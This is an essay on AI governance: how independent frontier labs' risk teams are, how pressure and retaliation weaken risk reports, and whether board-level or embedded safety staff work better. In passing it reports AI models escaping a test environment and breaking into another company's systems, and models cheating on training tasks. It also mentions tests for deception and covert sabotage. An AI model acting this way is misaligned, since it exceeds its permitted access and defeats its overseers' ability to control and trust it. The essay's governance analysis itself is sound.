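# The independence of AI risk teams and retaliation for candid findings

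## What AI risk teams produce, and why pressure makes their reports worth less

Companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, employ risk teams, under various names, to assess, document or manage the dangers of those models. These teams test whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen or break into a computer network, whether it deceives the people who train it, and how much it speeds up the development of its own successor. They also try to break the model's safeguards. They then write a risk assessment, which is their judgement of how dangerous the model is and whether the safeguards are sufficient.

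The company that pays an AI risk team usually also wants to release the model the team is assessing. It can overrule the team, move its members to other work or dismiss them. Assessors are independent to the degree that they can reach and report a finding without the people it inconveniences controlling their jobs, pay, budget, access or the text of their reports. No employee is fully independent. Yet boards, regulators and the public learn most of what they know about the dangers of unreleased models from documents that employees wrote.

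### The documents and the people who decide

A risk team works under its company's safety framework, the published rules on which dangerous abilities the company tests for and what it does when a model has them. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), staff track three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each area has two thresholds. A model that reaches "High" needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them during development as well. The framework covers severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In May 2026, OpenAI published a further document to match legal requirements in California and the European Union, and kept the older framework as the foundation (OpenAI, 2026).

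The best-known product of a risk team is the system card, which a company publishes alongside a new model to describe the tests it ran, the results and the safeguards. A risk report has a wider scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing one every three to six months, whether or not it has launched anything, and to including some models that only its own staff use. Each report must explain how a model might cause a catastrophe, what makes that less likely, how much risk remains and whether the benefits justify it.

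A safety case is an argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It breaks the main claim into smaller claims and gives evidence for each, a method engineers in nuclear power and rail have long used. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has much of this structure. Its section on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend) rests on eight numbered claims, the first being that models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities". The section then lists limitations and includes a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. An earlier trial run, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025), rated the risk of a model's own actions contributing to a later catastrophe as very low but not fully negligible. Anthropic published it with reviews by named human reviewers, one from two colleagues and another from METR, a nonprofit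 that evaluates AI models.

Some documents stay inside the company. At OpenAI, staff compile a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities and a Safeguards Report on the protections and the risk that remains. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders who recommend what to do.

The risk team does not make the release decision at either company. Anthropic's experts draft the risk report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what happens to the model. After deciding, they send the report, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. The board and the trust must approve a report beforehand only when the argument for going ahead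 relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models make the danger unavoidable anyway.

OpenAI's chief executive, or a designee, makes the final decision. Leadership can also decide without the advisory group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". The board may reverse the decision.

These people read the full text. At least 200 Anthropic employees also read it, under a commitment in the company's policy, and the rest of its regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions. Customers, legislators and researchers elsewhere get the public version. They cannot rerun the tests because they have neither the unreleased models nor the data, so the report's value to them depends almost entirely on how much they can trust the people who wrote it.

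### Four kinds of independence

An assessor can be independent in at least four ways, and can have some of them without the others.

The most obvious pressure comes from the company's control over jobs and pay. OpenAI's leadership appoints members of the Safety Advisory Group for one-year terms, so it can replace a troublesome member when the term ends instead of dismissing them. The companies set a higher bar for outside reviewers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out assessors who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially, and the company's scaling policy warns against reviewers whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on Anthropic and similar firms. No Anthropic employee could pass that test, because employees depend on the company for their pay.

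Assessors who aren't on a company's payroll can still depend on it. METR took no payment from Anthropic for an assessment there in autumn 2026, but it accepted free use of the models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

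A team's reporting line is the chain of managers it answers to. If that chain runs through an executive who has promised a launch date, the person with the most to lose from an awkward finding is the first to see it. Anthropic seems to recognize this problem, since staff who want to report a breach of its scaling policy can go to at least one executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the complaint concerns that officer, the recipients must include a board member.

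Assessors with secure jobs and a sympathetic boss may still have too little access to information. For METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* solely on Anthropic's internal report, and called the review relatively lightweight. For the autumn assessment, METR staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on computing power, headcount and benchmarks, but they did not try out the unreleased models themselves. Employees normally have much better access than any outsider.

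Finally, a company can control the published text. Anthropic had the right to veto the review by Jurkovic and colleagues or to redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed some wording but none of their conclusions. METR's longer *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. They could still publish their main conclusions and tell readers where a redaction mattered. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, wrote that METR controlled its methods and conclusions while Anthropic controlled the evidence.

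Heavy redaction has not been the norm so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, and METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, nothing important to its conclusions had been left out.

### How pressure weakens a report

Authors can weaken a report without writing anything false. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims that others could cleanly verify or falsify. Loose methods let an author choose among several defensible wordings for the same finding, and an author with a nervous manager will tend to choose the mildest. This can happen without the author noticing. Experiments on auditors have found that their judgement drifts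 in the client's favour even when they do not intend to deceive.

The wording of a finding can greatly affect what readers learn from it. In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The text it kept private was less certain, according to Brinsa. The best guess there was slightly under two, which was more probably an overestimate than an underestimate, though it was also plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

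Nothing in this shows that anyone pressured the report's writers, and 1.97 is less than two. But Anthropic treats a doubled rate of progress, where automated research is a plausible cause, as one sign that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Once a model crosses that threshold, the company must get a full outside review whenever it has significantly redacted the report. METR's evaluators agreed in their *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk had been low, but they thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Someone who read only the public sentence would be unlikely to guess that the judgment was so close.

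Managers may then edit the report. Much of this editing is useful. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, then issued an updated review and expected the company to change the public text along the same lines. But a reader of the final version cannot tell whether an edit corrected a mistake or removed a worry. Anthropic sends the internal criticism to the board along with the report, which helps the board and the trust but not other readers.

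A quieter method is to skip the awkward test. Every company has to leave out some tests for lack of time, staff or computing power, so it can always give an innocent reason. OpenAI promises to bring in outside testers if it judges that a release warrants deeper testing, and "when available and feasible". Bot Mutiny reports that during METR's stay, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe, before METR had reached any conclusion on the point. Anthropic may have had a good reason, but the question remains unanswered.

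Over time, pressure also changes who works on the team. People who keep raising objections get tired and leave, or the company removes them, and the team loses their knowledge of what recent reports left out. Their replacements learn from these departures what sort of report the company prefers. After a few years, managers may not need to soften reports, because the staff already write what the company prefers.

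Outside readers see almost none of the effects of pressure on a risk team. They can't tell from a report that a phrase was softened or a test abandoned. Redactions are easier to see, and Anthropic promises to disclose each one in its public risk reports.

Legislators get little more access than the public. In a letter of 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) declined on Anthropic's behalf to give a House of Commons committee the unredacted METR assessment, and accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied under the same title the same day, asking for a copy in confidence.

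### What a clean report is worth

A small calculation shows which reports lose value under pressure. Suppose that, before any report, a new model has a 20% chance of carrying a serious hazard. An honest team flags 90% of real hazards and raises a false alarm in 10% of safe cases. The figures are invented, but the pattern does not depend much on them.

Of 1,000 such models, 200 are hazardous and 800 are safe. The team flags 180 of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 80 of the safe ones, for a total of 260 flags. The other 740 models get a clean report, though 20 of them are hazardous. A clean report therefore lowers the chance that a model is hazardous from 20% to 20/740, or about 2.7%, while a flag raises it to 180/260, or about 69%.

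If managers suppress half of all flags, or authors withhold them out of caution, those models get clean reports too. Then 110 of the 870 clean reports are for hazardous models, so the chance of a hazard after a clean report is 12.6%. If every flag disappears, all 1,000 reports are clean and the chance is 20%, the same as before any reports were written.

| Share of flags suppressed | Flags that appear | Chance of a hazard after a flag | Clean reports | Chance of a hazard after a clean report |
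|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 260 | 69% | 740 | 2.7% |
| One in ten | 234 | 69% | 766 | 5.0% |
| Half | 130 | 69% | 870 | 12.6% |
| All | 0 | no flags appear | 1,000 | 20% |

The middle column stays the same because suppression removes real warnings and false alarms in the same proportion, so a flag that gets through means what it meant before. Pressure therefore makes reassurance less reliable without affecting the value of warnings, which is awkward for the companies because they mostly publish reassurance. Even suppressing one flag in ten nearly doubles the chance that a clean report hides a hazard, and a board that had set its limit at 4% would exceed it without knowing.

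In practice, pressure might not suppress real warnings and false alarms in equal proportion. Staff might drop only their weaker suspicions, removing all 80 false alarms and half of the real warnings. Every remaining flag would then be genuine, and a clean report would leave a 12.1% chance of a hazard. Or managers might suppress well-founded warnings, which threaten the launch most. If half of the real warnings disappear and all the false alarms remain, a flag has only a 53% chance of being right, and a clean report leaves a 13.3% chance of a hazard. Pressure can therefore make a flag more or less reliable, but it makes a clean report less reliable by about the same amount in all three cases.

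Skipping a test has the same effect as suppressing its result. If the skipped tests would have produced half of the flags, the third row of the table applies, even if the team reported honestly on every test it ran.

Doubt about a risk team's honesty can weaken its clean reports as much as suppression does. A reader who thinks a team is equally likely to be entirely honest or entirely silenced would put the probability of a hazard at 12.6% after a clean report, the same as if half of all flags were suppressed. A company with an exemplary risk team may therefore get little credit for its clean reports, because outsiders can't tell that the team is good. This gives the company a selfish reason to want independence that outsiders can see.

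### Why people stay silent

Retaliation means punishing someone for raising a concern, for example by dismissing or demoting them, excluding them from work or taking away their shares. Employers who retaliate seldom admit it. A pretext is a stated reason for a dismissal that hides the real one. Pretexts are usually easy to find, because most people who have worked somewhere for long have broken some rule. A chilling effect occurs when staff stay silent because they fear being treated as a colleague was.

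A simple condition ties these together. Let *p* be the chance that a warning changes the decision, and *B* what that change is worth to the person who gives the warning, conscience included. Let *q* be the chance of punishment and *L* the loss it would bring. Someone who weighs these things up will speak if

*pB* > *qL*

and otherwise keep quiet.

*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the case of Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024. He put nearly $2 million of vested equity at risk by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after the press took up the story, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

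If *L* is $2 million and the chance of punishment, *q*, is 10%, speaking up has an expected cost of $200,000. If the warning has a one-in-twenty chance of changing the decision, speaking up is worthwhile only if the speaker values that change at more than $4 million. If the company then dismisses a colleague who had raised concerns, and the rest of the team raise their estimate of *q* to 30%, that threshold rises to $12 million. This is a chilling effect, in which punishing one person discourages the rest of the team from speaking up.

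Futility affects the other side of the condition by lowering *p*, the chance that a warning changes anything. If the chance of punishment stays at 10%, but managers politely overrule one warning after another until staff think *p* is 1%, the bar is $20 million. That is higher than after the dismissal, even though nobody has suffered any retaliation. At *p* = 0, even perfect legal protection would not produce a warning, because staff would have nothing to gain by giving one. A company that protects its staff but doesn't listen to them should therefore still expect silence.

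The effect on staff depends on what they believe about *p* and *q*. They often cannot tell a dismissal for real misconduct from a retaliatory one, and when they cannot, both frighten them equally. OpenAI dismissed a safety executive in January 2026 on a ground she denies. Sayidali and colleagues remark of her case that hardly anyone could prove retaliation, and that this itself sends a message to those still inside. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom the company dismissed later that year, wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that everyone there "is left guessing where the line is". Vague rules raise *q* even for ordinary conduct, such as talking to an outside evaluator, because nobody knows in advance which conversation will be treated as forbidden.

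The condition is crude because it leaves out the professional credit that a warner may earn if proved right and the legal risk of having kept quiet, both of which favour speaking. But it does show that the speaker bears the whole loss, while most of the benefit of stopping a dangerous release goes to strangers. Good management cannot fully remove this imbalance. Even a conscientious employee will count only part of that benefit in *B*, so even in a decent company, more people will stay silent than is good for the public.

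### The company's own need for the truth

A serious objection to this argument is that a company needs true information for its own decisions. Executives who frighten their risk team into silence will release models that leak customers' data, help criminals or bring on lawsuits, and they will learn of the problems from press reports. On this view, a sensible company protects candour without being forced to, for the same reason that it wants honest financial accounts.

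The companies' published rules give the objection some support. Anthropic promises protection from retaliation to staff who report breaches of its scaling policy. It also promises to accept anonymous reports and not to use non-disparagement clauses to stop anyone raising safety concerns. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's record of changes, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the choice of reviewers. OpenAI lets any employee raise concerns about its framework and promises to investigate them. A company that wanted to hear no concerns would not have written these rules, but writing them is easier than keeping them when a launch is at stake.

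A company has a commercial incentive to pay for candid warnings and protect the people who give them, but the incentive is only as strong as the company's own stake in the outcome. Suppose a release would earn $1 billion and a hazard would cost the company $1.2 billion. If the chance of a hazard after a flag is 69%, the company's expected loss is about $830 million, so it does best to release anyway and the warning is worth nothing to it. If the same hazard would cost the world at large $10 billion, the expected harm is $6.9 billion, and the warning is worth a great deal to everyone else. The gap between the company's loss and the world's is widest for catastrophic risks, because a company can't lose more than it has.

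Competition also widens the gap. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. That may well be right, but it gives executives who believe it a reason to release a model even when the risk team has flagged a problem. The more firmly they believe it, the less use they have for the team's warnings.

The incentive also belongs to the company as a whole, but individual managers edit the reports. A product head whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may gain from softening a paragraph, even if that costs shareholders a lot of money three years later, when the product head may have left the company.

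A company can want the whole truth in an internal memo and still prefer to tell the public something more reassuring. Its need for good information helps protect the memo from pressure but does little to protect the system card, which is all that most outsiders will read.

Executives sometimes prefer not to know what a risk team has found. A written finding that a model has crossed a risk threshold obliges the company to add safeguards or get an outside review, and a written warning may later become evidence in court. A manager who understands this has a motive to keep the finding from being written down, which would deprive the company of information it needs.

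People who agree that self-interest alone doesn't protect candour enough still disagree about how to protect it. Some would set up a separate risk team that reports to the board, not to the executives who run launches. Others would put safety staff inside the research teams, where they can see problems early and change the model instead of commenting on it afterwards. Supporters of outside assessment want people from outside the company to examine its models and practices, and want its staff to be free to talk to them. Defenders of strict company control reply that some of this information is too dangerous or too valuable to circulate, so the company must decide who sees it and be able to dismiss anyone who shares it without permission.

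## The case for a separate risk team that answers to the board

Supporters of a separate risk team hold that people who judge a risk should not answer to people who profit from taking it. Jonas Schuett, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, develops this view for AI companies in two papers. Researchers often test the models they are building, and in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023), Schuett points out that they may play down a worrying result "consciously or not".

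Supporters of a separate risk team want someone who has written an unwelcome finding to be able to take it to a person with the power to act, without needing permission from the people it inconveniences. The team would report to the board because the directors have power over the chief executive. Supporters need not think that a risk team would care more about safety than researchers do, or judge the evidence better.

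Directors need such a team because most of them work part-time and learn about the company from the executives they are supposed to oversee, who may tell them what they want to hear. Schuett's example is OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Its members reportedly felt that he had withheld important information from them and even lied. Altman came back, and several directors had to resign. The episode shows that what a board knows can have serious consequences, though Schuett admits that it is hard to tell whether better internal reporting would have changed anything.

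### The three lines model

Most large companies outside the technology industry already have a standard way to divide this work, the three lines model published by the Institute of Internal Auditors. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applied it to AI developers.

The first line is the people who make and sell the product, and they are responsible for its risks. In an AI company, these are the research leads, the product managers and the executives in charge of research and products. The second line is the risk and compliance staff, usually headed by a chief risk officer. They provide expertise the first line lacks, and they monitor and challenge its work. The third line is internal audit, which takes no part in operations. It checks whether the other two lines' methods work and reports directly to the board, usually through the board's audit committee.

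The chief risk officer, in the second line, tells the board how dangerous a model is and what the company is doing about it. The head of internal audit, in the third line, tells the board how far it can trust that account. In Schuett's example, the head of internal audit might warn that "their method for evaluating risks is flawed".

Only internal audit is wholly outside management. In Schuett's scheme, the chief risk officer reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. Making the risk team itself answer to the board would therefore go beyond the standard model, or at least require the reporting line to the risk committee to be the stronger of the two.

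Schuett gives internal audit several jobs in risk assessments. Auditors would examine how the company decides which dangerous abilities to test for, since the results don't show which tests were left out. They would sit in on discussions of results and challenge convenient interpretations. They would also check whether staff follow the safety framework. A pause would cost the company a great deal, so the people involved have strong incentives to conclude that the safeguards are adequate and to comply with the framework only on paper.

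When Schuett wrote, the large technology companies had audit departments that mostly neglected AI's dangers to society, and research companies such as OpenAI seemed to have no audit department. He advised the technology companies to add AI specialists to their audit teams and the research companies to create such teams. He also thought companies should probably avoid giving second-line duties to their existing technical safety, ethics and policy teams, which rarely see themselves as responsible for managing risk. An AI company that followed this advice would have to hire a risk department in addition to its safety researchers.

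The model has been popular, especially since the financial crisis of 2007–08. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors in 166 countries, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it. But Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The research on internal audit alone is somewhat more encouraging. A survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany found that managers of audited units perceived a larger fall in risk than managers of unaudited ones, though the sample was small and the survey did not measure actual risk.

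### One bad test result, step by step

Suppose a test suggests that an unreleased model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended computer systems without human help. OpenAI would classify this ability as "Critical". The reporting lines Schuett describes determine most of the steps this result would take through a company, though he does not trace an individual result himself.

The researcher who ran the test gives the result to the research lead, who is responsible for the risk at the lowest level. The risk team must also receive the result, and should get the raw logs along with the summary. If it relied on the research lead alone, it would see only what the lead chose to show. Critics of the three lines model in other industries have made this complaint.

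The risk team repeats the test, looks for innocent explanations and writes its assessment. Research executives may correct mistakes and attach a dissent, but they should not be able to change the conclusion. The chief risk officer can report directly to the board, so an executive who softens one version cannot stop the risk committee from receiving the original. Internal audit examines whether the test was sound and whether everyone followed the framework, but doesn't make its own estimate of the danger.

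In the standard governance model, executives decide whether to launch, and the board can overrule them. Neither the risk team nor internal audit has a veto. But a board that can only reverse decisions may act too late, especially if the company has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which it cannot take back. A rule that nothing launches until the risk committee has read the chief risk officer's report would give directors more real power than a right to intervene afterwards.

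If the chief executive alone can dismiss the chief risk officer, the officer may lose the job after taking a concern to the board. Under the 2015 governance principles of the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision, the board or its risk committee should approve the dismissal of a bank's chief risk officer. The bank should also announce the dismissal publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. Neither the governance rules in Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework contains anything comparable.

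If executives release the model despite the finding, the chief risk officer and the head of audit tell their respective committees, which can ask the full board to reverse the decision or replace the chief executive. The company tells customers and regulators at this point only if a law or company policy requires it.

Such a structure is meant to make employees who speak up more likely to be heard and less likely to be punished. In the earlier example, an employee with $2 million at stake would speak only if changing the decision was worth more than $4 million to them. If a direct line to directors doubles the chance of being heard, and board control over dismissals halves the chance of punishment, that threshold falls to $1 million. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why supporters want both protections, because either one alone would lower the threshold only to $2 million.

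### What the companies have now

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group does much of what a second line would do. It approves the descriptions of how a model could cause severe harm, decides whether a model has crossed a threshold and judges whether the safeguards are enough. But management appoints the members and the chair, and the chair makes any final decision the group needs. The framework does not name the members or the chair. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

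The head of risk has little visible protection at OpenAI. According to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, the company's Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, lost two heads in under a year, and OpenAI publicly announced neither change. OpenAI disputes a later report that it disbanded the team in July 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

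The Safety and Security Committee sits above management. When OpenAI set it up in May 2024, its members included Altman, whose decisions it would review, and several of his senior staff. Altman had left it by that September, when Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns.

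OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025 strengthened the committee's position. It now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that regards the restructuring as a major loss for the public, lists the concessions that the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained in return for allowing it. These include the committee's power to require safety measures, up to halting a release, and a rule that directors consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide on safety and security.

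Kolter has testified in court that the committee formally requested a delay twice, that its requests for more data held up a model on many other occasions, and that the company had not pushed back. This is the best public evidence that a board committee at an AI company has used its powers, although nobody outside knows which models it delayed or why. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar". Such a voluntary delay is welcome, but the structure is tested only when executives want to release a model and the committee does not.

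Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee could win such a dispute on the facts. The committee's members work part-time, and the group found no public evidence that they have any staff of their own to oversee the company. It also complained that every Foundation director except Kolter sat on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation has since added Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who once led alignment research at OpenAI, to its board and to the committee. He is only a non-voting observer on the company's board. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

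OpenAI handled a real adverse result under its structure in August 2026. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had concluded the night before, after a few days of tests on the first Astra model, that it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. If a model has such abilities, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some of its training and testing. On 18 August it announced new safeguards and promised to update the framework. It restarted its largest training run ten days later and released the model on 3 September.

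The speed of the disclosure counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company trying to hide a finding would not have published it the next morning. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI improvised the safeguards because it had never written the standard the framework called for. Executives therefore had to decide what counted as safe enough for a model they were already preparing to launch, and preventing that is one of the main purposes of a separate risk function.

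Anthropic has no board committee with the same powers. Its closest equivalent to a chief risk officer is the Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's 2026 policy, this officer approves decisions to train or release models, checks major contracts against the policy, oversees the policy's resources and decides what its wording means. Anthropic describes the officer as "a designated member of staff" and gives no rule for appointing or removing one. In October 2024 it gave the job to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer. A founder is harder to intimidate than an ordinary employee, but the appointment put a first-line executive in what the three lines model would consider a second-line role.

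Anthropic's procedure for reporting breaches of the policy gives the board some independent information. Directors receive quarterly updates on all reports, whether or not an investigation confirmed them, and prompt notice of any confirmed breach that poses a material safety risk. In early 2026 Anthropic added a way for staff to ask informally whether something might be a breach. But the procedure covers only non-compliance, and a risk assessment can be far too optimistic without breaking any rule. An employee who disagrees with an assessment has to rely on the internal criticism that goes to the board with the report.

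The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the most unusual part of Anthropic's structure. It can elect and remove some of the company's directors, and in 2025 it appointed Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, to the board. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, the trustees had no financial stake in the company, served one-year terms and chose their own successors. A large enough majority of shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

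The trust receives regular briefings, and the board must consult it about changes to the policy. The trust can also declare on its own that a risk report is significantly redacted, which can trigger an outside review. But its main power, over who sits on the board, works slowly. The trust learns of a decision after executives have made it, except where Anthropic's case for going ahead relies heavily on the danger from competitors. Neither the trust nor the board is publicly known to have stopped a model.

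Anthropic promises to explain its decisions publicly. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company can use its risk reports to signal that it considers the industry's overall risk unacceptably high, even if it decides to proceed. Readers could then learn that executives had knowingly gone ahead.

Google DeepMind relies on councils of senior staff to review its risk plans. Under the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, when a model reached a warning threshold, the company submitted its response plan for approval to bodies such as its AGI Safety Council or its Responsibility and Safety Council. Co-founder Shane Legg led the first, and the chief operating officer co-chaired the second, which Schuett described as mostly concerned with upholding the company's ethical principles. The framework did not set out who appointed or removed council members, and no council is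 publicly known to have used its power to block a release. The councils may be rigorous, but the formal arrangement has senior managers reviewing management's own plans.

| | Three lines model, with the banks' rule on dismissal | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the assessment | Chief executive and the board's risk committee | Safety Advisory Group, then the chief executive | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, then the board and trust |
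| Who decides on release | Executives | Chief executive or a designee | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who can stop a release | The board | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee | The board; the trust only where its approval is required |
| Who can remove the head of risk | The board or its risk committee | Management appoints the advisory group and its chair | No published rule |
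| Who learns that executives overruled a warning | The risk and audit committees | The committee, if it asks; staff, on request and in summary | The board, the trust and at least 200 staff |

### What the EU's Code of Practice adds

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) turns much of this theory into commitments. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed. Schuett had noted that the Act contains no rules on internal audit and that the Code might supply some.

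Signatories to the Code must define who is responsible, at every level of the company, for "systemic" risks, the large-scale dangers of the most capable models. The Code follows the three lines model, with the board overseeing the three lines, and divides the work into four jobs: overseeing risk management, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring the risk owners, and giving assurance that the whole process is adequate.

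The Code also describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be sufficient. A board committee or another independent body oversees the process. The executives who run research and products own the risks. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also be in charge of research or products. A head of internal audit or someone in a similar role provides assurance. A company whose chief science officer also ran its safety policy would need to give the monitoring to someone else to fit this description.

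Signatories also agree to give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If Not For Private Gain is right that an OpenAI committee consists of part-time directors and has no staff of its own, that arrangement seems inconsistent with the commitment. On risk culture, the Code calls for leaders to set an example, for decisions to be open to challenge, and for staff to have the incentives and independence to assess risks without bias. It suggests anonymous surveys to find out whether employees feel able to raise concerns, and it prohibits retaliation against those who take well-founded concerns to the authorities.

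Companies with this arrangement are presumed to meet the commitment, but others may meet it in ways that suit their own structure. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) argues that internal audit would help companies fulfil their responsibilities under the Code, but a company can sign the Code without an internal audit department.

### Will anyone listen to it?

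A separate team can be left out of decisions, and executives can receive its report and launch anyway. Supporters reply that this is why the team must answer to the board, which can replace an executive who keeps putting profit before safety. Kolter's two delays suggest that a committee can at least be heard.

However, a committee cannot act on a warning that never reaches it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. According to Not For Private Gain, on 27 June OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI patched it and resumed testing three days later. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about these earlier signs. US Senator Blumenthal (2026)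 has asked OpenAI when the committee learned of the breaches and whether the company had rejected any of the committee's recommendations.

An independent risk team with access to the incident logs might have stopped the test in June, or it might equally have accepted the responders' advice. Reporting to the board would have helped only if someone on the team had understood the logs.

### Will it become a formality?

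Additional lines of defence can make everyone less careful. Schuett quotes two scholars of banking who summarise this criticism as "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Suppose one diligent checker misses 20% of serious flaws. If two checkers are each less careful because of the other and miss half, together they will miss 25%. The board may still think the process has improved because the company has twice as many checkers.

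Executives can also win over a nominally independent department without changing who it reports to. Schuett acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence internal auditors, and that some auditors side with management instead of monitoring it. He recommends adding outside auditors and thinks regulation will eventually be necessary, because developers should not "grade their own homework".

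His main reply is that these failures come from how companies set up the model and whom they appoint, not from the model itself. That is plausible, but it makes the model hard to test, because supporters can blame any failure on poor implementation and credit any success to the structure. The reply would be more convincing if supporters said in advance which features matter most. Control over dismissal and a power to delay releases are good candidates, because managers would find them hard to fake on paper.

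Anthropic commissions a yearly outside review of whether it kept its main procedural commitments, but the review does not cover substantive outcomes. The reviewers could confirm that the right people received a risk report on time, even if the report was wrong.

Audits can also delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4 in 2023, and Schuett thinks an audit that found flaws in the company's methods could have added weeks or months. He argues that the delay might have benefited OpenAI too, because hurried launches are expensive. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value after its Bard chatbot made mistakes in a public demonstration. But OpenAI now says it uses quick automated tests partly because it releases models more often. An auditor who needs two months per model cannot keep up, and would have to examine the testing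 process as a whole instead of each launch.

### Does it know enough about the work?

Researchers object that people outside a project, even those at the same company, cannot judge it well. Few people understand both AI and auditing. Schuett cites a critique that risk staff in banking often lacked the skill to challenge traders, and that those who worked close enough to learn the business tended to adopt its appetite for risk.

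Schuett proposes recruiting both auditors and AI specialists and teaching each group the other's field. Anthropic has shown that a company can also find technically able critics among its own researchers, by setting up a team whose explicit job is to demonstrate how its methods for aligning models could fail. Such people still depend on others to show them the evidence.

Access to raw results probably matters more than the number of checkers. Suppose a risk team and an audit department each miss a fifth of the flawed results they see, independently of each other. Together they miss 4%. If researchers pass on only nine in ten of the flawed results, the company misses 13.6%, because no one checks the other tenth. Adding a third, equally good team would cut this only to 10.7%. If the company instead keeps two teams but lets its auditors see all the raw results, while the risk team still sees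 nine in ten, the figure falls to 5.6%.

Even if a company formally grants that access, the risk team may still lack important information, because researchers never log much of what they know about a model. They have watched it behave oddly for weeks and know which test they would rather not run. The team can learn this only if researchers want to share it, and they may not want to if the team's job is to report them to the board.

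## The case for placing safety staff inside research teams

Embedding means placing safety staff inside the teams that build models. The main argument for it is that working alongside researchers is the surest way for an assessor to learn what they never write down. An embedded assessor attends the meetings where the team plans training runs, reads the logs as they arrive and hears colleagues complain that the model has started cheating on its training tasks. A separate risk team that receives the finished model may hear about none of this.

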